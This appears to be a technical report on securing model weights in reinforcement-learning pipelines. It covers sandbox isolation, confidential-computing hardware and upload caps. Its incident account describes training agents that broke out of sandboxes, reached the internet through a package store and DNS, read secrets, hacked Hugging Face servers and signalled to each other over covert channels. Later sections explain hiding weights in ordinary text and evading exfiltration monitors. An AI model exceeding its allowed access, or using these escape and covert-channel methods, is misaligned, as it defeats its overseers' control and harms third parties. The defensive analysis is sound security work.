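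If all three share a network, the sandbox can contact the engines directly. Some engines accept weight-update commands without checking who sent them, so code in the sandbox might obtain the weights without escaping it. Sharing a route to the internet is also dangerous, because an attacker who took over an engine could send the weights out through the route that sandboxes use to download software.

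Separate networks do not help much if a service connects them. For example, a package store that serves both sandboxes and rollout workers could pass malicious software from one to the other. In OpenAI's incident, a package store connected the sandboxes to the internet.

### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI ran training and evaluation tasks in the same container service. Many of these containers had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages.

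The behaviour began in reinforcement learning runs. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but left a file there. Within days, agents in separate rollouts were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another, and on 26 May agents used a flaw in it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's later report, an internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not understand its significance. This corrects Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI staff and reports that the company noticed nothing for more than a month.

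In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products. Some agents searched for the answers on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of its production dataset servers and download four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

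The events of 19 July are more relevant to the theft of weights, although OpenAI treats them as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container and take control of the host machine. They also gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers. They read 956 secrets, such as keys and access tokens, from a cloud service, and created public load balancers, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took over the machine at 15:59. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37.

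### Pauses and new isolation rules

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made this pause public on 18 August and disclosed a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release.

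OpenAI's new rules require high-risk code written by a model to run in virtual machines. The requirement also covers software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output, which seems to include programs that read the model's commands or grade its files. Two independent network barriers surround these workloads, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster, so a single failure should not open a route out. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, apart from a service that supplies stored web content. OpenAI checks the remaining connections for unusually large transfers and other signs of data theft.

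On 20 September, an agent found a gap in these barriers while trying to find out who wrote a blog post. Its search tool had returned nothing useful. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agent discovered that the sandbox's DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses, forwarded queries to the outside. The agent used such queries to question a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed it on 1 October.

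On 23 October, OpenAI published its policy of training frontier models without live internet access in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the September breach was an escape from an "offline world" that OpenAI had already built, so OpenAI had made the change before announcing it. The offline world is a collection of stored web pages in which models can still practise searching and browsing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify more access, but has not specified what those safeguards would be.

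OpenAI's training environment still has some connections to outside networks for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own test agents found flaws in almost all of these services. The agents also combined several bugs to escape from virtual machines, and OpenAI has sent fixes for them to open-source projects, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs.

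The offline policy covers what the model's tools can reach. It does not describe how OpenAI sends weights to its rollout workers or whether those transfers leave a data centre.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about weights

OpenAI's documents mention weights mainly when describing the clean-up. By 23 July, the company had locked down the weights of the research model family behind most of the attack. It later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them, which probably means replacing the keys that encrypt the files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists tighter control of access to weights among the company's responses but gives no details.

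One detail in the technical report suggests that copies are hard to track. Staff had reported that all workloads using this model family were shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from the family and shut it down. OpenAI calls it "low-traffic", which implies that it was still in use. If a developer can overlook a running model for six days while investigating a major incident, it may not have a complete list of the machines that hold its weights.

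OpenAI does not report that the agents copied any of its weights, but it does not rule out that they could have. It has not disclosed whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to weight storage, or whether the cluster that the agents controlled included machines with weights. It describes that cluster only as one that supported its virtual machine environments. The statement that the incident did not affect customer data or products does not cover the weights of an internal research model.

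Outside reviewers have not filled this gap. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The request therefore left out the cluster takeover, which happened six days later.

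### From an escape to a theft

An agent or outside attacker that escapes a sandbox controls the machine running the sandbox. If that machine holds no weights, the intruder still has to get past several more barriers to steal the model.

| Barrier | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Agents took control of the machine underneath on 9 and 19 July |
| Separation between sandbox machines and machines with weights | Agents moved through connected systems, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether they could reach any weights |
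| Permission to read the weights | No reported breach, though agents read many secrets |
| Spread of the weights over several machines | No reported attempt to collect them |
| Limits on outgoing data | Agents repeatedly reached the internet, but OpenAI reports no transfer close to the size of a model |

The number of separate barriers depends on whether the rollout workers and sandboxes share a cluster. A cluster administrator can usually start a container on any machine in the cluster and give it access to that machine's files and devices. The agents created such a container on 19 July. If the rollout workers are in the same cluster as the sandboxes, an attacker with administrator access can take control of enough workers to collect a complete copy of the weights, and the first four barriers fail almost together. If the workers are in a separate cluster with its own administrators and credentials,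 the attacker would need another way in.

MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) lists restricted access rights, managed encryption keys and approval by several people for sensitive resources among OpenAI's protections for weights. Human approval is more useful when an employee asks for a copy of a checkpoint than it is for weight synchronization, since nobody can approve every transfer in a run that makes hundreds of them. The rollout workers therefore need standing permission to receive the weights, and an attacker who controls a worker can use that permission.

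Getting the weights out is also harder than reaching the internet. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731 MB archive, which the agents copied into the company's environment. The FP8 version of GLM-5.2 is about 1,100 times larger. The DNS route would have been far too slow for a file of that size. A domain name has at most 253 characters, so at one byte per character, sending 800 GB would take more than 3 billion queries, or about 350,000 per second for the two and a half hours the run lasted. The load balancers of 19 July are more worrying, because such systems can carry large amounts of data.

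The agents in this incident were looking for answers to their tasks, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to steal weights. A human attacker could try to steal them through the same sandboxes, for instance by publishing a malicious package that agents are likely to install. A shared store can spread such software, as the agents showed when they replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

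### Running environments on separate hosts

A safer design puts the sandboxes on machines that never hold weights and lets them exchange only text with the inference engine:

1. The engine generates tokens until the model writes a command.
2. A small program between the two networks, here called the broker, checks the length and format of the command and forwards it to the right sandbox.
3. The sandbox runs the command.
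4. The broker collects the output, cuts it to a maximum length and returns it to the engine as text.

The sandbox has no network address for the engine and no credentials for the weight store. Even full control of the sandbox's machine then gives an attacker only the ability to send text to the broker. The broker must treat that text strictly as data and never load it as pickle. (Agents that operate a graphical screen also need to send images, and the software that decodes images is another possible target.)

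Running sandboxes and inference engines on separate machines adds protection that a virtual machine cannot provide. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents communicated across isolated environments by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. This method works only between programs that share a processor, so it cannot link a sandbox to an inference engine on another machine.

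The extra network distance adds little delay within one data centre. A rollout with 100 commands takes 0.1 seconds longer if each round trip takes 1 millisecond, and 10 seconds longer if each takes 100 milliseconds, as it can between distant regions. The engine can work on other rollouts while it waits, and agentic rollouts often take minutes anyway.

Having too few sandboxes causes longer delays. Liu and colleagues, who work for Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, consider a step with 10,000 rollouts that each perform an action lasting up to 10 seconds. The actions would take up to 100 seconds with 1,000 sandboxes, but could finish in 10 seconds with 10,000. They recommend at least one sandbox per rollout, with some prepared in advance so that GPUs do not wait for them to start. Too large a reserve wastes money on idle machines. Modal says its sandboxes start in hundreds of milliseconds.

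The engineering work is probably the greater burden. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an OpenAI security engineer who explained that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Every change can open a new route between networks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. His objection applies to complete disconnection. The broker design lets researchers keep working remotely, but someone has to adapt every environment to it.

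OpenAI's own changes delayed some of its work. On 18 August, weeks after the incident, a significant number of workloads for its upcoming Astra model were still paused, waiting for staff to move them to the new environments. Monitoring the models' reasoning and actions also takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored.

Isolation can also make training tasks impossible to complete. The agent that first probed Artifactory in May had a task it could not complete without the internet. In the July evaluation, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A developer that closes a network route therefore has to find the tasks that depended on it and either supply stored copies of what those tasks need or remove the tasks. Otherwise, the model has another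 reason to look for a way around the new barrier.

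## How far can encryption and attested hardware protect the weights?

Separate networks keep most intruders away from the weights, but anyone who gets through can usually read them in transit, in storage and in memory. Encryption can protect them in transit and in storage. Protecting them in memory is harder because a GPU has to compute with the unencrypted values. Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the machine's operating system and administrators from reading data while it is being processed. The computation runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, here called the protected environment.

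*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how to build such a system. The paper covers serving a finished model but not training, so the procedure below adapts its design to weight updates.

### A protected update, step by step

1. The trainer divides the new version into pieces and encrypts them. It then signs a list containing the version number and a hash of each piece. A receiver can check its own pieces without downloading the rest, and the version number prevents an attacker from passing off an old update as a new one.
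2. Each receiver attests its hardware and software. The hardware takes hashes of the software it loads at start-up and signs them with a secret key tied to the chip. The signed document also contains a public key that the receiver has just created.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key for that version with the receiver's public key, so only that receiver can use it.
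4. The receiver decrypts the weights inside the accelerator and loads them.
5. Once the workers no longer need the old version, the key service destroys its key.

| Step | Attacker it stops | Attacker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Someone who alters an update or sends a false one | Someone who controls the trainer |
| Encryption | Someone who taps the network or copies files from storage | Anyone who obtains the key |
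| Attestation | A false receiver, or a real one with altered software | Someone with a stolen attestation key |
| Key release | A genuine worker that requests shards it does not need | Someone who can change the key service's rules |
| Decryption inside the accelerator | A host administrator | Someone who takes over the inference engine |
| Destroying old keys | Someone who steals old files later | Someone who already has the decrypted weights |

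The key service can also limit what an attacker can collect from one hijacked worker, even in systems that expose every shard to every worker. If each shard has its own key and each machine receives only the keys it needs, the attacker can't decrypt the other shards and would need to hijack several machines to assemble a complete copy. The protection is weaker where a worker needs more than its own shard to convert the weights, as in Prime Intellect's GLM-5.2 test.

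Destroying keys is most useful for weights in cloud storage, where old snapshots pile up during a run. With TRL's default settings, a new worker needs at most the ten latest files. The developer could make the older files unreadable by destroying their keys, except those for checkpoints it wants to keep. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store encrypted weights in the hope of obtaining the key or breaking the encryption years later.

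The key service also needs to stop accepting old versions of the engine with known flaws. Otherwise, an attacker can start one of those versions, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Given SGLang's record of flaws, a developer using it would have to revise the list of approved software often.

### Who controls the keys?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient and may already be able to check attestation documents. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, change the access rules and decrypt them. A service on the developer's own machines doesn't depend on the provider's access rules, but the developer has to build it securely and expose it to a network. The third option is to run the service inside the protected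 environment, so the keys never leave it. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 in effect require this option.

The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the model. This works for a model that is rarely loaded, but a training run that sends new weights every few minutes needs the service online all the time. The regular schedule does make misuse easier to notice. If ten replicas run on 40 machines and each machine makes one request per version, a 41st request for the same version would need an explanation, such as a restarted worker.

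### What current accelerators protect

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU also needs an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

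The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys and exchange data through "bounce buffers", which are in memory that the host can read but contain only encrypted data. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also gives each message a tag that reveals any change to it. If the processor supports it too, a Blackwell GPU can instead encrypt the connection between them directly, which avoids copying data through the buffers.

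The dependence on the processor changes the fourth step of the protected update. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an arrangement in which the developer releases the model's decryption key to the confidential virtual machine, so the weights are readable in the processor's protected memory before they reach the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter design, in which only the accelerator can obtain the key and the processor forwards encrypted data.

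An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore also defeats the GPU's protection (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined an H100 from the position of a malicious host. NVIDIA's software encrypted the commands sent to the GPU but left information about them in plain text. An attacker could use this information to follow the GPU's activity and possibly to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The duration of some transfers also revealed their size.

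None of these findings exposes the weights. But the researchers could not assess the transfers made by CUDA, the closed NVIDIA software that an inference engine would ordinarily use to load weights onto the GPU. They also found that 1,042 of the GPU's control registers still returned values to the host in protected mode, and NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do.

### Links between GPUs and between machines

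Within a machine, GPUs exchange intermediate results and sometimes weights over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that eight Hopper GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, for up to eight GPUs.

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system is in full production.

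| Hardware | GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between these GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

The GLM-5.2 replica in Prime Intellect's test used 32 GPUs on four machines, so a protected group of eight GPUs would have covered only a quarter of it. A Vera Rubin rack could hold the whole replica, but not the whole test, which used 96 GPUs including the trainer's. The test would need two racks and the rollout fleet in the Beam report would need 120 racks, so weight updates would still have to travel between racks.

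RDMA, which carries most fast updates, works poorly with confidential computing because the protected mode stops outside devices, normally including network cards, from reading the GPU's protected memory. On hardware like the H100, the trainer would therefore have to write an encrypted copy of the weights to ordinary memory for the network card to read. This takes extra time, but it also means that someone with a stolen RDMA key would obtain only encrypted data. In principle, the protocol that admits Blackwell GPUs to the protected environment could also admit network cards.

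Another option is to encrypt traffic in the network hardware. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can do this at up to 800 gigabits per second, twice the speed of the cards Prime Intellect used. That would stop a network tap. But if the encryption starts only at the network card, it does not protect the weights from the host before they reach the card.

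On Amazon's cloud, customers have to turn on encryption for traffic between the machines in a training job. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* notes that this traffic usually includes weights, and that encrypting it can lengthen training, depending on how much the machines communicate.

### The measured overhead

NVIDIA tested confidential computing on a machine with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using SGLang and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in FP8. It varied the prompt length and ran between 4 and 256 requests at once. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9% across the 14 settings. The "98%" of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises applies only to the better results.

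A 3.9% loss is small for a rollout fleet. Alibaba's run for Qoder used roughly 2,500 GPUs for generation, so at that loss it would have needed about 100 more to produce the same number of rollouts. Attestation usually happens only when a worker starts, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

However, these tests measured a model that was already in GPU memory. NVIDIA lists slower transfers between the CPU and the GPU as a source of overhead. Inference sends little data over that connection, whereas a full-weight update may send the whole model, so updates could slow down much more than generation. Sending deltas would reduce the slowdown because they contain far less data to decrypt and transfer.

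### Attacks on protected environments

Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers on security flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP, six of them from 2025 or 2026. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and a key service can then refuse machines without the fix. In February 2025, for example, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on microcode, their lowest-level software. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, this let attackers load malicious microcode on machines using SEV-SNP. The blog also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

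TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, is harder to fix. The attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs less than $1,000. Intel and AMD encrypt this memory, but according to SC Media, their method is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. SC Media adds that neither company plans to fix the problem.

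An attacker with a stolen attestation key can pose as a genuine receiver. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without protection. In weight synchronization, the key service would receive a valid attestation document and send the decryption key to a machine the attacker can read freely.

If the key service accepts any genuine processor with approved software, a thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to request the weights without access to the developer's data centre. The service should therefore accept only chips that the developer has registered individually, so that a thief would need physical access to one of those machines. Physical access is still a serious concern when rollout workers run in another company's building, as they did for Composer 2, because that company's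 staff can open the servers.

Physical attacks on the GPU itself may be harder. NVIDIA's protection covers simple ones, such as recording traffic on the connection to the processor, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say it does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues explain that reading a GPU's internal connections or built-in memory would require opening a dense chip package, with a high risk of destroying it. A state-backed attacker could afford to ruin some GPUs, but would have to succeed on one that was running with the weights loaded.

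### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats the accelerator as its own security domain, which should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. The draft's requirements apply inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated zones for systems with direct access to protected weights. The table compares them with the NVIDIA hardware described above.

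| The draft's requirement | Current position |
|---|---|
| Accelerators encrypt all traffic between chips | Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs and Vera Rubin for 72, while Hopper does not |
| The accelerator controls access to its memory, and the host cannot override it | Blackwell depends on the processor's protected environment |
| The accelerator stores its keys where the host cannot read them | The GPU has its own identity key, but the weight key may go to the virtual machine |
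| Accelerators attest to remote parties and authenticate each other without trusting the host | The GPU can attest, but NVIDIA's service combines its evidence with the processor's |
| Accelerators run only signed code, including the programs that make up each workload | NVIDIA signs the firmware, but checking other code on Blackwell depends on the processor |
| Tamper protection covers every place where weights are unencrypted | NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

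Under the draft, an accelerator must also block the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and must finish encrypting outgoing data before restoring access. Links between facilities need two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products do not meet these requirements. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them has to negotiate with chip makers while the next generation of chips is still being designed.

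Signed code does not fully solve the problem either. A hijacked host can still combine permitted operations into a harmful sequence, which the draft calls a composition attack. For example, one operation might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send the buffer's contents to the host as if they were ordinary results. The draft suggests two defences. One is the approach of Ascend-CC, a research design that treats the processor as untrusted and has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations. The other is to merge operations into larger programs that the developer has checked for leaks. The draft leaves open whether either would work for training.

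### If the engine itself is compromised

An authorized receiver has to decrypt the weights to use them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size. The inference engine therefore holds the decrypted weights, and an attacker who takes over the engine can copy them from inside the protected environment.

Attestation proves which code a machine has started, but not that the code is free of errors. It would not have prevented attackers from using the SGLang flaw to broadcast a model's weights, because an engine with the flaw is the software that the developer approved and would pass. Attestation also may not detect an attack that begins after start-up, or code that the engine loads later, such as the cache files that vLLM does not verify.

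The usual response is to put as little code as possible in the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a general-purpose loader that receives, decrypts and runs a model. The loader contains no secrets, handles the weights only as inference requires, and communicates only through one predefined channel. The developer starts from an empty software image and adds only the components the loader needs. Reviewers check the source code, and teams independently build the program and compare the results. If the build process is fully reproducible, a difference may mean that someone has tampered with one of the build systems.

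This approach would remove many of the known weaknesses. A rollout worker does not need a command that broadcasts its weights to any address a caller chooses, support for pickle files, or an interface for running arbitrary functions. Developers could leave these out even if they kept the rest of the engine.

But the code that remains is still large. The loader has to run the model at full speed on many GPUs, which usually requires an operating system, GPU drivers, PyTorch and much of an engine such as vLLM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic themselves list the Linux kernel and PyTorch among the possible sources of flaws. They expect a well-designed loader to change rarely, which is realistic for serving a finished model but less so for reinforcement learning, where engineers keep changing the engine to support new models and faster transfers. Each change needs another review, and a rushed review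 weakens the protection. The engine also processes text from sandboxes, where an attacker may control the content.

A developer can reduce the amount of code it must trust by placing a small, separately reviewed program between the engine and the network. This program would accept signed updates and send out only generated text. A hijacked engine could not open its own network connection, but it could still hide pieces of the weights in the text. The amount of text the program lets through would limit how fast the weights could leak this way.

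## Where can a security boundary and a rate limit be placed?

Even if a hijacked engine hides pieces of the weights in its text, the developer can cap how much data leaves in total. If only text has to cross the boundary where the cap is enforced, the cap can be too low for a thief to copy the model in a useful time, but if weight updates have to cross as well, it must be high enough to carry them.

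### The upload-limit argument

Ryan Greenblatt argued for a cap on uploads in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most files worth stealing, such as emails or source code, are small enough to upload in seconds. A frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while the text it writes is compact. If the link out of a data centre is slow enough, even an attacker who controls every server inside cannot send the model out over it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, likewise notes that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

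The cap does not depend on detecting the attacker or on the servers running flawless software. A reader commenting on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* adds that a limiter can run on a simple processor, which makes it easier to check than most security software.

The weak point is how much text a successful model produces. Greenblatt starts from the Chinchilla scaling rule, which says that a developer makes the best use of its computing power by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. He expects a company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer, because beyond that point the company would benefit from training a better model. If a model with 1 trillion parameters, or 2 TB in BF16, writes as many tokens for its users as it saw in training, it writes 20 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, they take up 40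 TB, which is 20 times the size of the model.

Greenblatt therefore proposes compressing the text with the help of a weaker model whose theft would do little harm:

1. An outer data centre receives the user's question and passes it to an inner one, which alone holds the protected weights.
2. The strong model writes its answer in the inner data centre.
3. A program there encodes the answer using the weaker model's predictions. A token to which the weaker model gave probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a token it considered 99% likely takes about 0.014 bits and a one-in-a-thousand surprise takes about 10.
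4. The outer data centre has the same weaker model, decodes the answer and sends it to the user.

In his optimistic case, a token takes 0.1 bits on average, so the 20 trillion tokens would come to 250 GB, an eighth of the model's size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further for the most capable models. They would answer questions only from a weaker "gateway" model, within a fixed number of bits, and the gateway would write the full text.

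Greenblatt would enforce the cap by running all outgoing data through a few cables that are physically too slow to carry the model quickly, and attaching several independent counters to them. He said he was not a security expert, and gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply prevent all theft except physically carrying the weights out, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defence.

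*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that attackers can also compress the weights before sending them, so a cap based on the model's full size offers less protection than it seems to. It recommends limiting transfers between systems inside the data centre as well as uploads.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

With a cap on total traffic, the developer also has to choose between serving many users and keeping the cap low. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model whose servers send out 1,000 GB a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about one day to steal the weights. The attacker would have to hide them in text that looks normal, for instance by choosing between two plausible next words according to the next bit of the stolen file.

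The defence is to replay answers on a trusted server. An engine picks each token by combining the model's scores with random numbers, which are determined by a secret starting value (the seed). A trusted copy of the model with the same seed should pick the same token. Replaying an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished answer in parallel. GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so honest servers also produce some mismatches, and an attacker can hide among them. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic an attacker could use to less than 0.5%, which would lengthen the theft in their example from one day to more than 200.

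*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers instead of judging each token alone. An attacker who did not know the seed set off the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the hidden bits to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On one of the four models, the monitor never caught this attacker within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate tested.

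At that rate, sending 1,024 GiB would take about 290 trillion tokens, so the weights themselves are fairly safe. Small secrets are more exposed, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, less than one long rollout. If the developer keeps encrypted snapshots in cloud storage, a thief who obtained the key this way would only need a copy of the files to read them. RAND makes a similar point about algorithmic insights, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

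Verification would also be harder to run on rollouts than on customer traffic. The trusted server needs the version of the weights that generated each rollout, so it becomes one more machine to synchronize and protect. The false-alarm guarantee from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues holds only while the model, the prompts and the software stay the same as during calibration, but in reinforcement learning the model changes at every step.

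### When the permitted traffic is the model itself

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small experiment that ran into the main difficulty. It tested whether a cap on traffic between machines could show outsiders that a company was running models without training new ones. Ordinary inference stayed below the cap of 1 MB per second, but loading the model onto the machines at the start exceeded it. One remedy the paper suggests is an exception for infrequent bursts, but a disaggregated rollout fleet receives a burst of weights with every update.

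Greenblatt suggested a related way to keep the two kinds of traffic apart. If training and inference are distinct phases, a developer can train in one data centre under even stricter limits and then carry the finished weights to another by hand. Reinforcement learning rules this out because it alternates between training and inference for weeks.

The effect on a cap is easy to calculate. Let *M* be the size of the model, *f* the fraction of it that each update contains, and *T* the time between updates. A link that carries the updates needs a capacity of at least

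*C* = *fM*/*T*.

At that capacity, the whole model takes

*M*/*C* = *T*/*f*.

The size of the model cancels out, so a larger model gives no extra protection. The average delta that Fireworks AI reports is 1.98% of a full checkpoint. The company says that a new version reaches all its clusters within "a few minutes", so five minutes between updates is a reasonable assumption. Then

*T*/*f* = 5 minutes / 0.0198 ≈ 253 minutes,

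or about 4.2 hours. For a 1,024 GiB model, the link carries about 73 MB per second, which is an ordinary speed for a business internet connection.

A real link would probably be faster. If each delta has to arrive within one minute to keep the workers from falling behind, the link needs five times the capacity and could carry the model in about 50 minutes. A counter that also limits the volume to one delta every five minutes would restore the 4.2 hours. Full checkpoints add traffic too. With two of them in every 50 updates, which roughly matches the savings Fireworks reports, the average update is about 60 GiB, and at that rate the whole model could be sent in 1.4 hours. The developer could avoid the extra traffic by delivering full checkpoints some other way, but workers that restart would have to wait for them.

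However, a thief cannot normally use the whole link, because the stolen data would displace the deltas and someone would notice that the rollout workers were missing updates. A careful thief might take only the spare capacity. At 5% of the link, copying the model would take three and a half days, which is still short compared with a run of several weeks.

These times apply to a thief on the trainer's side of the link. An attacker who has taken over the remote rollout cluster receives the model through normal weight updates, so a cap on the trainer's outgoing traffic doesn't stop them. The rollout cluster needs its own cap, which can be much lower because the cluster sends back only rollouts.

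### A boundary that only tokens cross

Suppose instead that the boundary encloses both the trainer and the rollout workers. Updates then stay inside, and only text has to leave, for example commands to sandboxes on other machines. A batch of 512 rollouts of 32,768 tokens, at four bytes per token, comes to

512 × 32,768 × 4 bytes ≈ 67 MB.

At 67 MB per step, sending out 1,024 GiB, the size of the model, would take 16,384 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would send out about 6% of that amount.

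| What crosses the boundary | Data per five-minute step | Time to copy 1,024 GiB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-weight updates | 1,024 GiB | 5 minutes |
| Deltas and two full checkpoints in every 50 updates | 60 GiB on average | 1.4 hours |
| Deltas only | 20.3 GiB | 4.2 hours |
| Tokens of 10,000 rollouts | 1.2 GiB | 2.9 days |
| Tokens of 512 rollouts | 64 MiB | 57 days |

The table assumes that the thief sends the weights uncompressed and uses all the permitted traffic. A thief who compressed the model to a quarter of its size would need a quarter of the time in every row, and one sharing the link with legitimate data would need longer. The token rows also assume that every rollout reaches its full length and is sent out in full. Logs and monitoring data would add to the total.

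The advantage shrinks as batches grow, because token traffic rises with the number of rollouts and the size of a delta does not. At about 166,000 full-length rollouts per step, the tokens would be as large as the delta. That is a very large batch, but the largest fleets could perhaps generate it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume up to roughly 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token. At that speed, the 8,576 inference GPUs in the Beam report would generate about 170 MB of text per second, more than twice the capacity of the delta link. At 1,200 tokens per second, which Hugging Face estimates for a much smaller model, they would generate about 21 MB per second.

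A large fleet therefore benefits from the wider boundary only if most of its text stays inside. Much of it can stay. The trainer is inside, so rollouts don't have to leave to be scored and learned from, unless the scoring program runs elsewhere. In an agentic task, the model's reasoning can stay inside too, since a sandbox needs only the commands. The sandbox's replies can be long, but they are incoming, so they don't count toward the outgoing limit. Compression reduces the size of the text that does leave. A developer who wants a low cap has to measure how much text each training task sends out, and redesign the tasks that send too much.

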